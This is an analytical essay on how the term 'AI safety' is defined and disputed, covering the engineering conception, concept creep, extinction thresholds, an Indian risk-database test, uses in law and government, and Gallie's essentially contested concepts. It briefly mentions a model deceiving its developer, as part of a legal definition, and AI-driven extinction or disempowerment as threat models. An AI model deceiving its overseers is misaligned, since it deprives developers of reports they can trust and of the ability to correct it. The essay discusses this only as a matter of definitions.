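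The case for the Engineering Conception is also stronger than this comparison suggests. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people have confused AI safety with "alignment", which means steering systems towards human intentions, and that this looser sense of "safety" has helped developers depart from established military standards. If so, tying the word to engineering methods might reduce harm by making it harder for a company to call a system safe without the usual evidence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have the opposite worry, that a company could follow engineering methods and ignore dangers those methods miss. Both are possible, and nobody has measured which does more harm.

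### Harms that the field takes for granted

Harding and Kirk-Giannini admit in a footnote that researchers in the field largely assume that certain outcomes are harmful and that it is possible to measure whether those outcomes occur. Research that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field.

This makes the boundary less definite than "if and only if" suggests. A government laboratory might train chatbots never to criticise the president because its staff sincerely believe that such criticism harms the nation. If the researchers' own beliefs decide what counts as aiming to reduce harm, this is AI safety research. If the targeted outcome must actually be harmful, excluding the laboratory requires a theory of harm, and the theories in use depend on a disputed baseline and utility function.

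In a less extreme case, an illustrator who loses work to an image generator is worse off, but her former clients get cheaper pictures. The field needs an answer to whether this is a harm at all, yet under the Safety Conception, an economist who studies that question may not be part of the field.

### Naming one outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, would avoid these questions by giving the problems separate names. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), he distinguishes the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" from that of getting banks' AI to make fair loans, and argues that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks, similarly advises people worried about deepfakes to say "deepfakes".

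There are good reasons to use separate names. An investigator can look for unfair lending in a bank's records, compare the applicants and order the bank to change its software. No such records exist for human extinction, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. The two problems therefore need different evidence and probably different experts, even if some of the same training methods help with both. Albergotti adds a comparison with the American workplace safety agency, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

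Naming extinction also makes H, the list of harms in the schema for safety claims, very precise. Whether everyone is dead is a matter of fact, and nobody has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. Some people who share Yudkowsky's concern go further and set a numerical threshold. They call an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks, "safe" if deploying it has no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

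That standard specifies the harm, the measure and the limit without using any synonym of "safe". It is also very lax. An AGI with a 40 per cent chance of killing two billion people would pass, although its expected death toll would be at least 800 million. So would one certain to kill 900 million. The people who use the standard don't think such risks are acceptable. They treat 50 per cent as a milestone for researchers rather than a limit for regulators, because they believe that current methods would make disaster almost certain, and that anyone who could get the chance below half for a system powerful enough to be useful could probably get it much lower without great difficulty.

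A standard this narrow cannot distinguish a good medical chatbot from one that recommends fatal doses, since neither will kill a billion people. It also omits outcomes that worry the same researchers. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the problem as a threat to human survival or of "permanent disempowerment", which would include a world where humanity survived only as a few million people kept as pets by machines. Adding disempowerment to the standard loses much of the precision gained by naming a single outcome, because someone then has to decide how much control people must lose, and over what, before it counts.

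### Concept creep

Yudkowsky describes a narrow term that others are trying to broaden. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, also find that the term has broadened, but they count concern about extinction as part of the broadening.

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the phrase "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The concept later crept horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as online bullying and bullying among adults at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

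Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the standard engineering definition of safety, which limits harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that safety in AI has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, and also existential risk. They argue that it has also crept vertically, from death, injury and severe psychological damage to lower mood and emotional dependence on chatbots.

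Their example of existential risk is open to question. Killing everyone is about as severe as harm to human health can be, so an engineer could count it as an extreme case of the old concept. Fearnley and Habli reply in effect that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and the ability to create a valuable future. This point holds for disempowerment, but it does not make extinction itself a new kind of harm.

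The choice of baseline also affects the result more generally. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", and anyone who starts from it will see work on bias as a later addition. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, tells Albergotti that foundational work on AI safety always had a broad definition and that other people are trying to narrow it. Each history has some support, because different groups used similar words for different work before they had much contact. Fearnley and Habli have shown that "safety" now covers more than it does in engineering standards, but not that one community's concept grew from the engineering one.

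Fearnley and Habli do not say whether broadening the concept of safety is good or bad overall, but they describe effects of both kinds. A broader concept encourages developers to look for more ways a system can hurt people. It also gives anyone who writes a safety case a reason to specify which harms the case covers, since readers can no longer assume that "safe" refers to physical injury. But a field that covers nearly everything can become overloaded. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", which means presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

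As a compromise, Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harms to the traditional list but leave out systemic ones, because current methods for assessing safety can't deal with them. Defining the field this way would make its boundary depend on the tools available. Biased hiring, for example, would become a safety problem once somebody invented a good enough method for assessing it. The compromise is still a sensible way for an engineering team to plan its work.

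### Whether a new version would help

In *ASTRA*, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026), who are building a database of AI risks in India, count something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. They intend this test to be simple enough for laypeople. Caste bias in a lending model qualifies because developers could retrain the model on more representative data, but a flood that destroys the computers doesn't. They also exclude unemployment, digital addiction and the intended use of autonomous weapons.

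The test itself is not circular, because its terms (a risk, a new version and a reduction) can all be explained without the word "safe". The reasoning behind it is weaker. Aggarwal and colleagues define AI safety risks as hazards from design flaws that make a system depart from its intended function. They then have to explain why malicious deepfakes count, since an image generator that produces a convincing fake is performing its intended function. They answer that the design lacks "robust safety guardrails". But one must already know which guardrails a safe design needs to recognise that as a flaw, so in this case the definition depends on the idea of safety.

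Without the definition, the test would cover too many harms. A new version of a chatbot could reduce addiction by ending every conversation after half an hour, and a new version of an autonomous weapon could refuse to fire. A version that did nothing would reduce almost any risk from AI, including unemployment, so the test would cover nearly everything that Aggarwal and colleagues want to exclude.

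They could require the new version to go on doing its job. That would exclude the weapon that never fires, because firing is its job. But the maker of a companion app that earns money from long conversations could then claim that the app's job is to keep people talking, and addiction would be outside the field for that app but inside it for a homework tutor. The test works well for separating faults in software from faults in buildings and power supplies, but it is much less useful when people disagree about what the AI should be doing.

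### Safety in law and government

Governments have used the word "safety" in several of these senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* with SB 1047, a Californian bill with "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its full title. In the Blueprint, safety includes protection from unintended harms such as discrimination, with independent audits to check for them. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, dealt mainly with incidents that would cause mass casualties or very large financial losses.

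Wang points out that a model could be safe by one of these standards and unsafe by the other. Loan software that turned down qualified Black applicants would violate the Blueprint's principle but fall outside SB 1047. A general-purpose model might pass every audit for discrimination and still help someone attack a power grid.

Wang suggests that AI safety works as a "boundary object", which lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on an exact meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, put civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under one heading. The vagueness probably made it easier for people with different worries to support the order. It is less helpful to a company that wants to know what it must do, so laws usually define their own terms. According to Singhal, California's later frontier AI law uses the phrase "critical safety incident" for events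 that include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A lawyer can apply that definition without deciding what safety is in general.

An institution's name can matter more than a word in a statute, because it affects what people expect the institution to do. An early description of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Fearnley and Habli quote, listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. Singhal reports that in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. Biased outputs have no obvious place in that remit, unlike a model's ability to help hackers.

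Nelson had already accused the British of narrowing the term when they announced the institute in 2023, but that accusation is hard to reconcile with the institute's own list. The new name at least makes the narrower remit easier to see. Someone who thinks the government should also deal with biased software can no longer assume that a body with "safety" in its title is doing so, and has to ask who is responsible for it.

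### An essentially contested concept?

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) thought that disputes about some words, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice", never end even though both sides argue sensibly. He imagines a game similar to skittles in which nobody keeps score and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that their team plays the game the way it should be played, and no rule can settle which team is right.

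Gallie lists seven conditions, and AI safety meets the first five fairly well:

| Gallie's condition | AI safety |
|---|---|
| The concept praises an achievement | Calling AI "safe" is normally praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Avoiding deaths, injuries, unfairness and loss of control |
| People can rank the parts differently | Some put survival first, others present injustice |
| New circumstances can change what counts | Chatbots made emotional dependence a new concern |
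| Each side knows that others contest its use | Yudkowsky and Nelson each accuse others of changing the term |
| Everyone accepts the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition helps to develop the achievement | Unproven |

Gallie requires an original example, which he calls an exemplar, to distinguish a contested concept from a confused word. If the two teams learned the game by imitating the same great players, they are arguing about how best to continue one tradition. Otherwise, they may be playing different games under one name. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats this condition as the key to Gallie's theory, although other interpreters give it less weight.

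AI safety has no clear exemplar. Engineers look back to work on aircraft and power stations, while people worried about extinction look back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Yudkowsky. Nelson looks back to academic research on algorithms and the trust and safety teams of technology companies. The best candidate may be *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning that several of these groups cite, but research on biased lending did not develop from it. Gallie does allow the exemplar to be a loose set of similar traditions, as with democracy. However, a description broad enough to include all these groups, such as the long effort to make dangerous technology less dangerous, would hardly exclude any confused word connected with technology.

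The evidence on whether competition helps is mixed. Gallie thought rivalry could improve every team's play, as when one team bowls faster to win over the other's supporters. Fearnley and Habli's point about safety cases modestly supports this, since disagreement about scope pushes people to say which harms they mean. But rivals who want to convert each other have to take notice of each other's work, and the collaboration pattern Roytburg and Miller found looks more like separation than rivalry.

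By Gallie's own conditions, then, AI safety looks more like one name for several projects than an essentially contested concept. If so, using several names should remove much of the dispute. People could discuss extinction risk, fairness in lending and accidents with self-driving cars without deciding which of these is really AI safety.

One objection is that all the projects share an aim. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a general, widely accepted concept from the more detailed conceptions people have of it. Everyone might accept the concept of preventing harm from AI and disagree only about the conception. This describes the situation fairly well, but an aim as broad as preventing harm doesn't require a shared name. Doctors and firefighters both try to prevent deaths without needing a common name for their work.

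Using separate names for different harms would only partly settle the dispute. Some researchers already use "existential safety" for extinction and similar disasters. Others adopted "alignment" as a narrower term, but its meaning broadened too. People also have a reason to fight over the word "safety", because opposing AI safety makes a politician sound reckless in a way that opposing a project with a technical name does not.

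The parties disagree about substance as well as words. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", that attention to unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. They also describe a "scoping argument", that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Both arguments can be made without the word "safety". A government with £100 million to spend on reducing harm from AI would still have to decide how much to give each project, even if the two had different names.
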